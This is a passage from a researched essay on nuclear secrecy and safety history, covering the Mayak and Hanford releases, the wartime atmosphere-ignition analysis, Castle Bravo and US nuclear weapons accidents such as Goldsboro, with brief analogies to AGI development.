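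The doctors worked for a state that was hiding the accident, which is a reason for some suspicion. They also examined villagers, but most of the fallout landed on the plant itself, where workers had to clean it up. In *The 1957 accident*, Vasilenko, Aladova and colleagues (2019) were still using archives to assess the cleanup workers' doses. Some of these workers may therefore have died early, but this is not evidence for 200 early deaths.

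Cancer caused by radiation usually appears years later and looks like any other cancer, so researchers have to estimate the number of cases by studying large groups. Russian researchers followed 21,427 people from villages along the fallout track for 50 years. They reconstructed each person's dose from where that person had lived, then compared cancer deaths at higher and lower doses. They attributed about 26 of 1,039 deaths from solid cancers (those other than blood cancers) to radiation. The estimate is uncertain because about a third of the group had moved away or disappeared from the records, and because the result depends heavily on the few people with the highest doses.

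Most of the 270,000 people under the plume were not in that study. Standring and colleagues report a collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses, of about 5,800 person-sieverts for the evacuees and the people who stayed. Radiation planners commonly assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5 percent per sievert (100 rem), which would imply some 290 deaths over the lifetimes of the whole population. Adding up many tiny doses is crude, and experts advise against treating the result as a body count. Still, 200 is a believable estimate of eventual cancer deaths, but a poor one of immediate deaths.

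Radioactive waste in the Techa River may have killed more people than the 1957 explosion did. Studies of people living along the river found that deaths from solid cancers rose by about 61 percent per 100 rad, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 127 percent. Researchers have attributed about 49 to 55 cancer deaths among them to radiation. Nearly all of the waste had entered the river by the end of 1951, though some accounts attribute these deaths to the explosion.

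Mayak's own workers received much larger doses. *Risk of mortality from diseases of the circulatory system* covers 22,377 people hired between 1948 and 1982, whose average gamma dose was 43 rad, about fifteen times the average stomach dose in the study of villagers. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* leaves out cancers of the lung, liver and bone because plutonium collects there. It finds that the workers' deaths from other solid cancers rose by about 16 percent per 100 rad, or 12 percent after allowing for plutonium in the body. *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers* reviews earlier research that found far steeper increases in liver cancer with plutonium dose, especially in women, though only 26 of the workers who died of liver cancer had known plutonium doses.

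The Soviet state gathered much of this evidence in secret, and it is now some of the world's best data on long, slow exposure to radiation. American and Russian scientists studied it together for about thirty years. The US Department of Energy stopped its funding after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and many results were still unpublished when *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reviewed the program.

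### Rumors, disbelief and acknowledgment

Garbled news of the 1957 accident reached the West within months. In April 1958 a Danish newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident" and linked it to Soviet weapons tests. In May, Soviet visitors to the Brussels World's Fair told CIA informants about an accidental atomic explosion near Chelyabinsk that had killed perhaps several score people. According to a CIA report of March 1959, food stores closed in Kamensk-Uralskiy and people lined up to buy supplies from trucks. Some leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters that ordinary people could not get. By 1961 the agency also had an account of burned villages and a radioactive Techa River.

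The public heard a fuller story in November 1976, when Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in exile in Britain, wrote in *New Scientist* that stored nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals. He mentioned it in passing and was surprised when people refused to believe him. The chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish, and the Soviet government denied it. Medvedev then searched Soviet journals for studies of radioactive plants, fish and animals. He used the species and contamination levels they reported to estimate the location and size of the polluted area.

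In 1977 an American campaign group used the Freedom of Information Act to get some of the CIA's papers. The agency released 14 documents and withheld 15, mainly on national security grounds, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. American nuclear regulators visiting the Soviet Union showed their hosts a newspaper article about the accident, but the hosts said they knew nothing about it.

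The Environment & Society Portal maintains that the CIA had a clear picture of the Kyshtym disaster by 1960 and kept it quiet to protect the nuclear industry. The documents support only part of this. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret CIA memo to the agency's director, called a massive explosion of stored waste "scientifically incredible" and described the event as a reactor accident. The agency knew that something serious had happened but was wrong about the cause. The memo does support the charge about motive, at least for 1978, because it advised against publishing an account partly on the grounds that the CIA might get caught in the middle of the US debate over nuclear power and waste.

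Government scientists were no better at explaining the accident. William Stratton of Los Alamos, who had compiled the first catalogue of criticality accidents, and his colleagues rejected Medvedev's reasoning in *Science* in 1979. They thought a steam explosion in a tank "most improbable," according to Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019). Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach at Oak Ridge then repeated Medvedev's search through the Soviet literature. In *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), they confirmed a large contaminated zone and linked it to an accident involving fission waste.

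Soran and Stillman (1982) reexamined the evidence at Los Alamos for the Department of Energy in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*. They accepted that land had been contaminated but blamed years of careless dumping and ruled out a waste-tank accident. They were right that Mayak had contaminated the Techa River before 1957. They also suggested that a dried-up waste pond might have exploded if it contained ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent, a mixture close to the real chemistry of the accident. But they assumed that the Soviet plant had copied Hanford, and they thought the stories of a disaster were mostly rumor. Medvedev, working from published journals, had come closer to the truth than analysts with access to intelligence reports, although he greatly overestimated the deaths.

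In June 1989 a Soviet deputy minister, Boris Nikipelov, finally confirmed the 1957 explosion at Mayak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the official news agency said that no one had been hurt or killed and that the accident had been kept secret for so long because the plant was military. The agency put the release at 2 million curies, which left out the nine-tenths of the radioactivity that had fallen close to the tank.

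### The Green Run

Hanford also released radioactivity in secret, in one case deliberately. On December 2 and 3, 1949, operators dissolved about a ton of reactor fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual three months or so, and they bypassed the equipment that normally removed iodine from the exhaust. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting plutonium production from the air. The stack released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, roughly twice as much as planned. Nobody warned the people downwind, and poor weather kept much of the iodine near the ground.

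The Green Run remained secret until 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of Hanford's records under pressure from local journalists and campaigners. The records also showed that Hanford had released more than 700,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to the early 1950s, most of it in the first few years, when routine production was rushed. The Green Run accounted for only about 1 percent of the total.

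A government-funded project then estimated how much radiation local people had received. Radioactive iodine fell on grass and passed into the milk of cows that ate it, so small children who drank milk from family cows near the plant received the highest doses. Some may have received more than 200 rad to the thyroid. The CDC-funded Hanford Thyroid Disease Study examined 3,440 people born near Hanford between 1940 and 1946. Its final results, published in the early 2000s, showed no increase in thyroid disease with higher estimated doses. This is evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a smaller one, because researchers had to reconstruct childhood diets half a century later, and errors in dose estimates tend to hide a link with disease.

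### What the two states had in common

Disclosure delays for the main releases were long in both countries:

| Release | Approximate amount | Official acknowledgment | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine iodine from Hanford, mostly 1944–1947 | Over 700,000 curies | 1986 | About 40 years |
| Discharges into the Techa, mostly 1949–1951 | Over 2.7 million curies | Around 1990 | About 40 years |
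| Green Run, 1949 | 8,000 curies of iodine | 1986 | 36 years |
| Mayak tank explosion, 1957 | 20 million curies, 2 million of it off site | 1989 | Nearly 32 years |
| Dust from Karachay, 1967 | 600 to 5,400 curies | Around 1990 | About 23 years |

American democracy gave outsiders better ways to end the secrecy, though it did not produce faster disclosure while the records stayed classified. Americans could demand documents by law, publish what they found and sue. Soviet citizens had to wait for the political opening of the late 1980s, which the 1986 Chernobyl disaster had helped advance.

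Mayak and Hanford were both secret, so openness does not explain why Mayak did much more damage. Geography explains part of the difference. Both plants returned reactor cooling water to a river, but by Soran and Stillman's figures the Columbia at Hanford carries about a thousand times as much water as the Techa at Mayak. The US government had also cleared two small towns from the Hanford site before the reactors started, while Mayak was upstream of dozens of villages. Soviet state doctors monitored exposed villagers from the 1950s onward, whereas nobody systematically studied Hanford's neighbors until after 1986.

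### Four effects of secrecy

Secrecy harmed residents first by leaving them without a warning. A warning mattered most for iodine, because families near Hanford could have avoided most of the Green Run dose by giving up fresh milk for a few weeks. Mayak dumped waste into the Techa River out of haste, but villagers kept drinking the water because nobody told them about the waste during the two worst years. After the 1957 explosion at Mayak, officials had measurements within hours and still let people eat contaminated grain.

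Secrecy also prevented outside criticism. Independent engineers could not question a design in which one failed cooling system could make a tank explode, and doctors downstream could not object to the contamination of the river. A Soviet commission investigated the explosion and blamed the head of the chemical plant and its chief engineer, and Mayak's director lost his job. But the officials judging the accident belonged to the same system that had set the plant's priorities. Medvedev and the Oak Ridge researchers later learned a great deal from public journals alone, which suggests that outside experts might have contributed much in the 1950s.

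The third effect, a failure to learn between sites, is clearest in the American response. In January 1978 the Energy Department's under secretary, Dale Myers, told Congress that his department could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded, though one had happened twenty years earlier. Hanford had 149 older single-walled tanks, some of which contained nitrates mixed with chemicals that could act as fuel. In 1990, a year after the Soviet admission, Congress ordered the department to identify and monitor the tanks that posed a serious risk. Later studies found the danger of an explosion smaller than many had feared, so the United States was lucky that the delay did no great harm. Secrecy wasn't the only reason for the delay. Myers's department had read the CIA reports, but without Soviet technical details its experts trusted their own assumptions.

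People also could not claim compensation for an injury that the government had not admitted. The Soviet state did give evacuees new housing, but without an explanation. Russia did not pass a law granting benefits to people exposed to radiation from the Techa and the explosion until 1993. In the United States, people downwind of Hanford began suing its former contractors in 1990, and the last cases ended in 2015. The government had promised to cover the contractors' costs, so taxpayers funded the defense. By the time of the lawsuits, many records and memories had faded, which made it harder to prove that radiation had caused a particular illness.

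### The case for secrecy

Some of the secrecy had a sound military purpose. Gases from a reprocessing plant can reveal how much plutonium it makes, and the Air Force staged the Green Run to learn how to interpret such emissions. In 1949 the Soviet Union had one tested bomb, while the United States had many more. Publishing exact figures for Mayak's releases would have helped the United States estimate how fast the Soviet Union was catching up. The CIA's confusion in 1978 suggests that secrecy did keep useful details from the United States.

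The harm done by alarming people is a reason to give clear advice early, though officials could also use it to defend secrecy. People in Kamensk-Uralskiy were afraid and lined up for food even without an announcement, and much of their fear came from rumors that spread because there was no reliable information. The late evacuations uprooted thousands of people for almost no medical benefit. The military argument doesn't justify three decades of silence either, especially about waste that had long since reached the river.

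A government can hide a plant's output and still tell people what not to eat or drink. Less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion, a fire broke out in a reactor at Windscale that made plutonium for Britain's bombs. Within days officials banned milk from nearby farms, and they eventually extended the ban to about 500 square kilometers. Windscale was a state-owned weapons plant working under heavy pressure, and the government withheld the full inquiry report until 1988, but the plant's neighbors still got the warning they needed most. A classified AGI project might have equally good reasons for secrecy, and it too could warn the people at risk without publishing its methods.

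## Predicting a catastrophe before the first test

Operators of nuclear plants could learn from criticality accidents, but a few dangers were too large for trial and error, so the American program's scientists had to assess them in advance. They were right about a reactor in Chicago in 1942 and about the first atomic bomb in 1945, but in 1954 they badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini.

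### Chicago Pile-1

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first nuclear reactor in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium. Chicago Pile-1 was a stack of 45,000 graphite blocks with about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. It had no containment building, only a rubber enclosure, and its control rod was a wooden plank with a sheet of neutron-absorbing cadmium nailed to it. These details come from *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website of a book that argues against building superhuman AI.

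General Groves had ordered a building for the experiment outside the city, but construction fell behind. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge at Chicago, went ahead on campus without the city's residents knowing. He later explained that he didn't ask the university's president because the president would have had to say no, which Compton thought was the wrong answer. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, reportedly turned white when he found out.

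On December 2, 1942, Fermi ordered the control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. The ratio *k* reached about 1.0006, and the radiation doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down.

The power rose slowly because of delayed neutrons. Most neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at once, and in a graphite pile these prompt neutrons cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons had been prompt, a *k* of 1.0006 would have doubled the power roughly every second. But about 0.65 percent of them come out seconds to a minute later, as some of the fission fragments decay. While *k* exceeds 1 by less than 0.65 percent, the prompt neutrons can't sustain the chain reaction without the delayed ones, so the power rises slowly enough for people to push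 a rod back in. Fermi knew this beforehand and used less than a tenth of that margin.

If Anyone Builds It credits the pile's safe operation to Fermi's understanding rather than to any visible safety measures, which seems right, but it also concedes that an unforeseen effect could have left part of Chicago uninhabitable. Fermi could also approach the threshold from below, counting neutrons as the pile grew and checking his theory at each step. The later hand-run experiments at Los Alamos also went step by step, and two of them ended in deaths when something slipped. None of this justified leaving the university's president out of the decision. The university and the city bore the risk because the building intended for the pile was late.

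### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller was already thinking about a fusion bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would make light nuclei fuse. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures, when they collide very fast. Teller asked whether a bomb might also fuse the nitrogen in the surrounding air. If that released enough energy to ignite the next layer of air, the reaction might spread around the world.

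Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to visit Compton, who was on vacation by a lake in Michigan. Nautilus dates the trip to July 1943, but *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) places it in 1942, which fits the Berkeley meeting better. Bethe worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely," as he recalled in a 1991 interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). Bethe said that he soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too once he got back.

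Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later wrote out the argument in full, as an energy budget. In air with *n* nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimeter, fusion supplies energy at a rate of

½ *n*² ⟨*σv*⟩ *Q*.

Here *σ* is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, *v* is their relative speed, the brackets mean an average over all collisions, and *Q* is the energy from each fusion. The air loses energy when hot electrons swerve as they pass nuclei and give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The paper's safety factor is the energy lost to radiation divided by the energy gained from fusion. Both grow with *n*², so the density cancels and the ratio depends only on temperature. If it stays above 1 at every temperature, the air always cools faster than fusion can heat it, so the reaction dies out.

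Nobody had measured *σ* for two nitrogen nuclei, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" assumes that any pair that touched would fuse. It also assumes that all the fusion energy stayed where it was released. Even with these assumptions, the safety factor was about 1.6 at its lowest. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan includes, thinks the physicists found this uncomfortably low given the uncertainties. But the minimum applied at around 100 billion degrees, far hotter than any bomb they had in mind could make the air. Bethe (1946) put the air around an atomic bomb at about one million degrees, cooler than the center of the Sun. In a very large fireball, light would also collide with the hot electrons and carry off still more energy.

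Bethe had a second argument that did not depend on the budget. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and hold them at higher temperatures for billions of years. If the nuclei of these elements reacted easily, stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He called this supplementary evidence, because physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory.

The written report on whether a bomb could ignite the air came after the first bomb test, Trinity, on July 16, 1945. Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, dates it to August 14, 1946. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but Wellerstein had seen only a reference to it. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations. Wellerstein notes that Teller had a reason to emphasize the earlier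 uncertainty, since he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe. The 1946 report still left a "distant possibility" that the air might burn through some more complex process, and called further work "highly desirable."

At the test site, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy New Mexico or the whole world. Conant was so startled by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

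### Three in a million

A specific number first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. In her account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

No known calculation supports the figure. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. He asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Philip Ball wonders in Nautilus how much of the interview really took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and Kent infers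 that Compton probably did give Buck the figure.

If so, the person who approved the work thought a risk of that size was roughly acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting future generations. Kent calculates that a risk of global catastrophe should be no higher than about one in 10¹⁵ per year to match ordinary radiation protection policy. Bethe would have rejected such calculations. Time reported that soon after the war he told senators ignition "seems extremely unlikely," but he later insisted that it was impossible and that probabilities had nothing to do with it.

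Before Trinity, only people inside the project could check the reasoning, and according to Bethe even Compton hadn't seen the calculations. Bethe published an explanation in March 1946, when outside scientists were worried about the upcoming naval tests at Bikini. One of them, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics but thought the case for running even the slightest risk looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He feared a public reaction against science if the safety argument turned out to be flimsy.

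The full 1946 report stayed classified until 1973. Before the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the analysis from first principles, and they reached essentially the same answer. Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, tried again with computers after a magazine article revived the fear in 1975. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel 1975) uses deliberately extreme assumptions. It assumes a 375-megaton explosion (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT) and treats each nitrogen nucleus as a target with five times its actual area. The reactions in the air still died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. Four years later, Livermore physicists calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

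### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb design called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), or 5 according to Ord. The explosion released 15 megatons, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

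The usual explanation for the miscalculation is that the designers treated lithium-7 as inert. The fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the share of lithium-6 at 40 percent, and the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. Fast neutrons from fusion also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, releasing another neutron, so the lithium-7 supplied extra fuel. Ord reports that it contributed more energy than the lithium-6 did. As of 2014, the government kept the exact cause of the miscalculation classified, so outsiders couldn't fully check this account.

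Castle Bravo's yield of 15 megatons was within the range its designers had allowed for. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) cites a message of February 18, 1954, in which Los Alamos gave the test's scientific leaders a maximum yield that large, which was "not expected" but should be allowed for in safety planning. The task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, used an even higher figure to set aircraft distances, which may have saved lives. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Defense Department agency, so neither was disinterested, but the message they cite was written before the explosion.

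They also argue that the high yield did not cause the disaster downwind. A 7-megaton test later in the series made a cloud almost as tall as Bravo's, and every Castle test at Bikini left some contamination on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 110 miles from the explosion. Bravo was worse partly because it went off on a reef, and the pulverized coral carried radioactive material back to earth within hours. The task force exploded four of the six Castle devices on barges, partly to reduce this kind of fallout, but put Bravo on land because the scientists wanted more measurements from it.

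Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press on March 31 that the wind had shifted south of its predicted path. The task force's own leaders disagreed, finding that the forecast had been off by about 10 degrees at the important altitudes, well within normal error. The safety plan had too little margin, because an ordinary forecasting error could defeat it. The device had been ready on February 27 and 28, when the winds were somewhat better, but orders forbade firing before March 1. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, complained afterward that he would rather prepare each shot and then wait for suitable weather.

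On Rongelap the fallout looked like snow, and children played in it, according to the National Security Archive's *It's the 70th anniversary of the Castle Bravo nuclear test* (2024). The task force evacuated 28 American servicemen and 236 islanders, but took about two days to reach the islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 island residents who received too much radiation. A Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and its crew of 23 had no warning. The area's boundary was a poor guide to fallout anyway, because the military had drawn it to keep spies away. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens (very roughly 290 rad), against a limit of 3.9 for the commission's own staff. One crew member, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have made worse.

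News of the accident spread around the world after the boat returned to port on March 14. The US government offered medical help but refused, on security grounds, to tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash. It enlarged the danger zone tenfold, and in January 1955 it paid Japan $2 million. Strauss claimed that the islanders had been moved out "immediately." The islanders received no compensation for their exposure until the mid-1960s, according to the National Security Archive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected calls to halt testing, though public anger over Bravo helped lead to the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests.

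### Worst cases, best estimates and outside checks

Ord uses Bravo to question the wartime physicists' confidence that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The physicists of 1954 had more time and knew more about fusion, but still made a serious error. He thinks a calculation on which humanity depends should have less than a 1 percent chance of such an error, and doubts that the wartime work met that standard.

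The comparison is fair, but the two predictions were of different kinds. Bravo's predicted yield of 5 or 6 megatons was a best estimate, and it was wrong because it omitted one reaction. The nitrogen calculation was a worst case, which used assumptions that favored burning and still found that the nitrogen would cool. When the task force asked Bravo's designers for a worst case, the actual yield stayed within the figure they gave. Bravo is therefore evidence mainly about the risk that the nitrogen calculation might have left out a process altogether, which the physicists who made it admitted in 1946, and less about the errors it was designed to allow for. Bethe's argument from the stars partly addresses that risk. Fermi was in the strongest position because he had a good theory and could test it at each step. A worst-case argument also needs a theory that can identify the worst case, and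 AI developers don't yet have one for alignment.

Every later analysis found that Trinity could not have ignited the atmosphere, so its safety was not a matter of luck. Independent checking does not explain it either, because the outside checks came after the test. It is harder to say how good the scientists' grounds were in July 1945, because the fullest account of them dates from 1946.

Oppenheimer took Teller's question to his superior at once, leading physicists worked on it, and Teller had it checked again before testing a much larger bomb. Ord praises this response and suspects that other teams would have dismissed the idea. But he objects that a handful of scientists from one country, who badly wanted the bomb to work, had no right to decide for everyone else whether their checking was good enough. The same danger could have come from a rival. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister,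 recalled that Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer when he asked whether a fission chain reaction would certainly stay under control.

Both judgments can be true, because the second doesn't require the physics to be wrong. Choosing how much risk to impose on two billion people doesn't take a physicist, unlike calculating whether air can burn. The war made an open debate impossible, since even asking the question in public would have revealed the bomb. But a second group of cleared scientists could have worked separately, with orders to find the strongest case against the test, as Ord proposes. Breit's group later did the first part of that job in secret.

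## Weapons accidents and the design of safer bombs

The armed forces had to keep each finished bomb safe for years while crews flew it, stored it and parked it beside thousands of gallons of jet fuel. A weapons accident, which the US military calls a Broken Arrow, is the loss, burning, crash or damage of a nuclear weapon. No known American weapons accident has caused a nuclear explosion, but a single switch prevented one at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961.

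### The official list of 32 accidents

The main public record is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, which describes 32 accidents. According to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), the department prepared it because of a missile explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. Most of the entries are aircraft crashes, fires and emergencies. With details added by the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), the entries record more than 80 deaths, mostly of aircrew.

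The department's definition of an accident covers any event in which a weapon or one of its radioactive parts burned, exploded or went missing, as well as contamination, hazards to the public and unauthorized launches that could start a war. Many of the accidents it counts involved no usable bomb. Early weapons had a removable nuclear core, called a capsule, which crews usually carried in a separate case or left behind. Without the capsule, a crash could set off the bomb's conventional explosives but not a nuclear explosion. In 16 of the 32 accidents, the capsule was not in the weapon or only parts of weapons were present. Fifteen accidents involved at least one complete weapon. The department gave no details of the remaining accident, which happened in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968.

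Twelve of the first thirteen accidents, up to March 1958, involved no complete weapon, but this was true of only four of the next nineteen. The United States was replacing capsule weapons, whose cores were kept separate, with sealed-pit weapons, which contain their nuclear material at all times. Separating the core from the bomb had been a crude protection, but one that was hard to defeat. The military gave it up to make weapons quicker to use, and a crash could now involve everything needed for a nuclear explosion.

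The list is also incomplete. The first version, published in 1968, had only 17 accidents. Maggelet and Oskins (2014) point out in *How Many Broken Arrows?* that even the longest version omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962, although the Pentagon told the press about at least two of them at the time. Newsweek reported that President Kennedy heard of more than 60 accidents soon after taking office, including two in which crews had launched nuclear-tipped antiaircraft missiles by mistake. Neither launch is on the official list.

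Less serious events, which the military calls incidents, are not on the list. In one 1966 incident, a warhead came off a Navy missile, fell eight feet and was dented. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, an internal record from the 1960s, covers both kinds of event and runs to 225 pages. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found that at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Most of these incidents were probably trivial, but the definition depends on visible damage, so it can leave out an event that came close to disaster without breaking anything.

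### Goldsboro

In the early 1960s the Air Force kept some of its B-52 bombers in the air at all times with nuclear weapons aboard, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On January 24, 1961, the right wing of one of these bombers failed over Goldsboro, and the aircraft broke up. Three of the eight crew members died. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, or more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

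Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, describes what happened inside one of the bombs. He draws on a formerly classified review from 1987 and a film for internal use, both from Sandia, the laboratory that designed the electrical systems of American bombs. The bomb went through nearly the whole sequence that it would have followed in an attack:

| Step | In an attack | At Goldsboro |
|---|---|---|
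| Arming pin | The crew pulls it out with a cord from the cockpit | The twisting of the bomb bay pulled it out |
| Generator | Starts when a cable pulls free as the bomb drops | Started as the bomb fell out |
| Pressure switches | Respond to air pressure as the bomb falls | Operated |
| Parachute | Opens to slow the bomb | Opened |
| Timer and batteries | The timer runs, and the batteries supply low and high voltage | Both worked |
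| Crush switch | Sends the firing signal when the bomb hits the ground | Sent the signal |
| Ready-safe switch | The crew sets it to "armed" with a 28-volt signal from the cockpit | Stayed on "safe" |

The pin had to move horizontally, which should have made it hard to remove by accident, but its designers had not allowed for an aircraft breaking up around the bomb. Once the pin came out, the fall triggered most of the remaining steps automatically, because they were designed to distinguish a falling bomb from a stored one.

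The other bomb's arming pin stayed in and its parachute didn't open, so it hit the ground at full speed. The 1987 review reports that its conventional explosives detonated, although the official list records no explosion. Part of the bomb, containing enriched uranium, sank into waterlogged farmland. The Air Force dug down 50 feet without finding it, then bought the right to control any further digging there.

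In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote an assessment of the accident. According to Global News, the bomb had four safety mechanisms, but one did not work in the air and the breakup of the aircraft had defeated two others. That left what Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" between the country and a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit could have closed it. The public knew about the crash but not the assessment, which the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained through a freedom of information request. It appeared in the press in September 2013, more than half a century after the accident (KVPR 2013).

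Wellerstein answers two arguments from readers of the memo who thought the danger was exaggerated. The Goldsboro bomb had a nuclear core, and readers who believed it didn't were confusing it with a bomb that another crew had dropped near Savannah, Georgia, in 1958. The danger at Goldsboro was that the bomb's own firing system would set off all its detonators together, as it was designed to do. Other readers argued that a crash cannot set off an implosion bomb because all the detonators have to fire at the same instant, but that is only a good reason to doubt that an impact would cause a full explosion.

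A better objection is that the last switch worked. The Sandia film accepts that some people could say the bomb behaved as designed, but adds that ready-safe switches had been operated by accident in some 30 other incidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a case from the following year. Four hydrogen bombs of a different type had their ready-safe switches in the armed position when they came off an aircraft that had been on alert overseas. An engineer spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft's wiring, which had connected an unused heating circuit to an arming line. The Pentagon did not classify the incident as an accident.

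Nobody has published the number of switches in service or the conditions in which they failed, so there is no sound way to calculate the chance of an explosion at Goldsboro. It may have been small, but stray electricity could defeat the kind of safeguard that remained, and a bomber breaking apart has many live wires. In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told officials that crashes in North Carolina and Texas had avoided a nuclear explosion only because two wires did not cross.

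According to Stevens, who later ran Sandia's weapon safety department, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bomb respond better to such a crash, and kits for it were in the supply pipeline. After the accident, the Air Force took bombs of this type off alert until it had installed the kits. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that the armed forces installed safety modifications promptly.

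### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft while refueling above Palomares, on the coast of Spain. Seven of the eleven people aboard the two aircraft died. The bomber was carrying four hydrogen bombs. When two of them hit the ground, their conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium over the area. Searchers found the third on land but did not recover the fourth from the sea until April 7. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

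Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the American air base at Thule, Greenland. One of the seven crew members died, and fire destroyed all four bombs. Workers spent four months removing about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The base had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles, so the political scientist Scott Sagan treats the crash as one that could have led to accidental war.

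In September 1980, a repairman dropped a heavy wrench socket in an underground Titan II missile silo at Damascus. The socket bounced and hit the missile, causing a fuel leak. The Air Force evacuated the area and sent in specialists. About eight and a half hours after the leak began, the fuel vapor exploded, killing one member of the team and injuring 21 others. According to Nukestrat's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents*, the blast threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The Air Force recovered it intact and found no contamination.

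These accidents called for two different protections, neither of which could replace the other. At Palomares, the conventional explosives spread plutonium without any nuclear explosion, which called for less sensitive explosives. At Goldsboro, the firing system nearly received everything it needed for a full nuclear explosion, which called for better switches.

### The 1968 limits

An implosion bomb compresses its core by detonating the explosives around it at many points at once. A fire or a crash is more likely to set off the explosives at a single point, which would push the core sideways and break it up. A weapon is called one-point safe if this produces almost no nuclear energy. In April 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission on weapons, set a numerical standard. If a detonation began at any one point, the chance of a nuclear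 yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT had to be no more than one in a million. The design had to ensure this without a separate safety device. Some earlier American designs had not been one-point safe.

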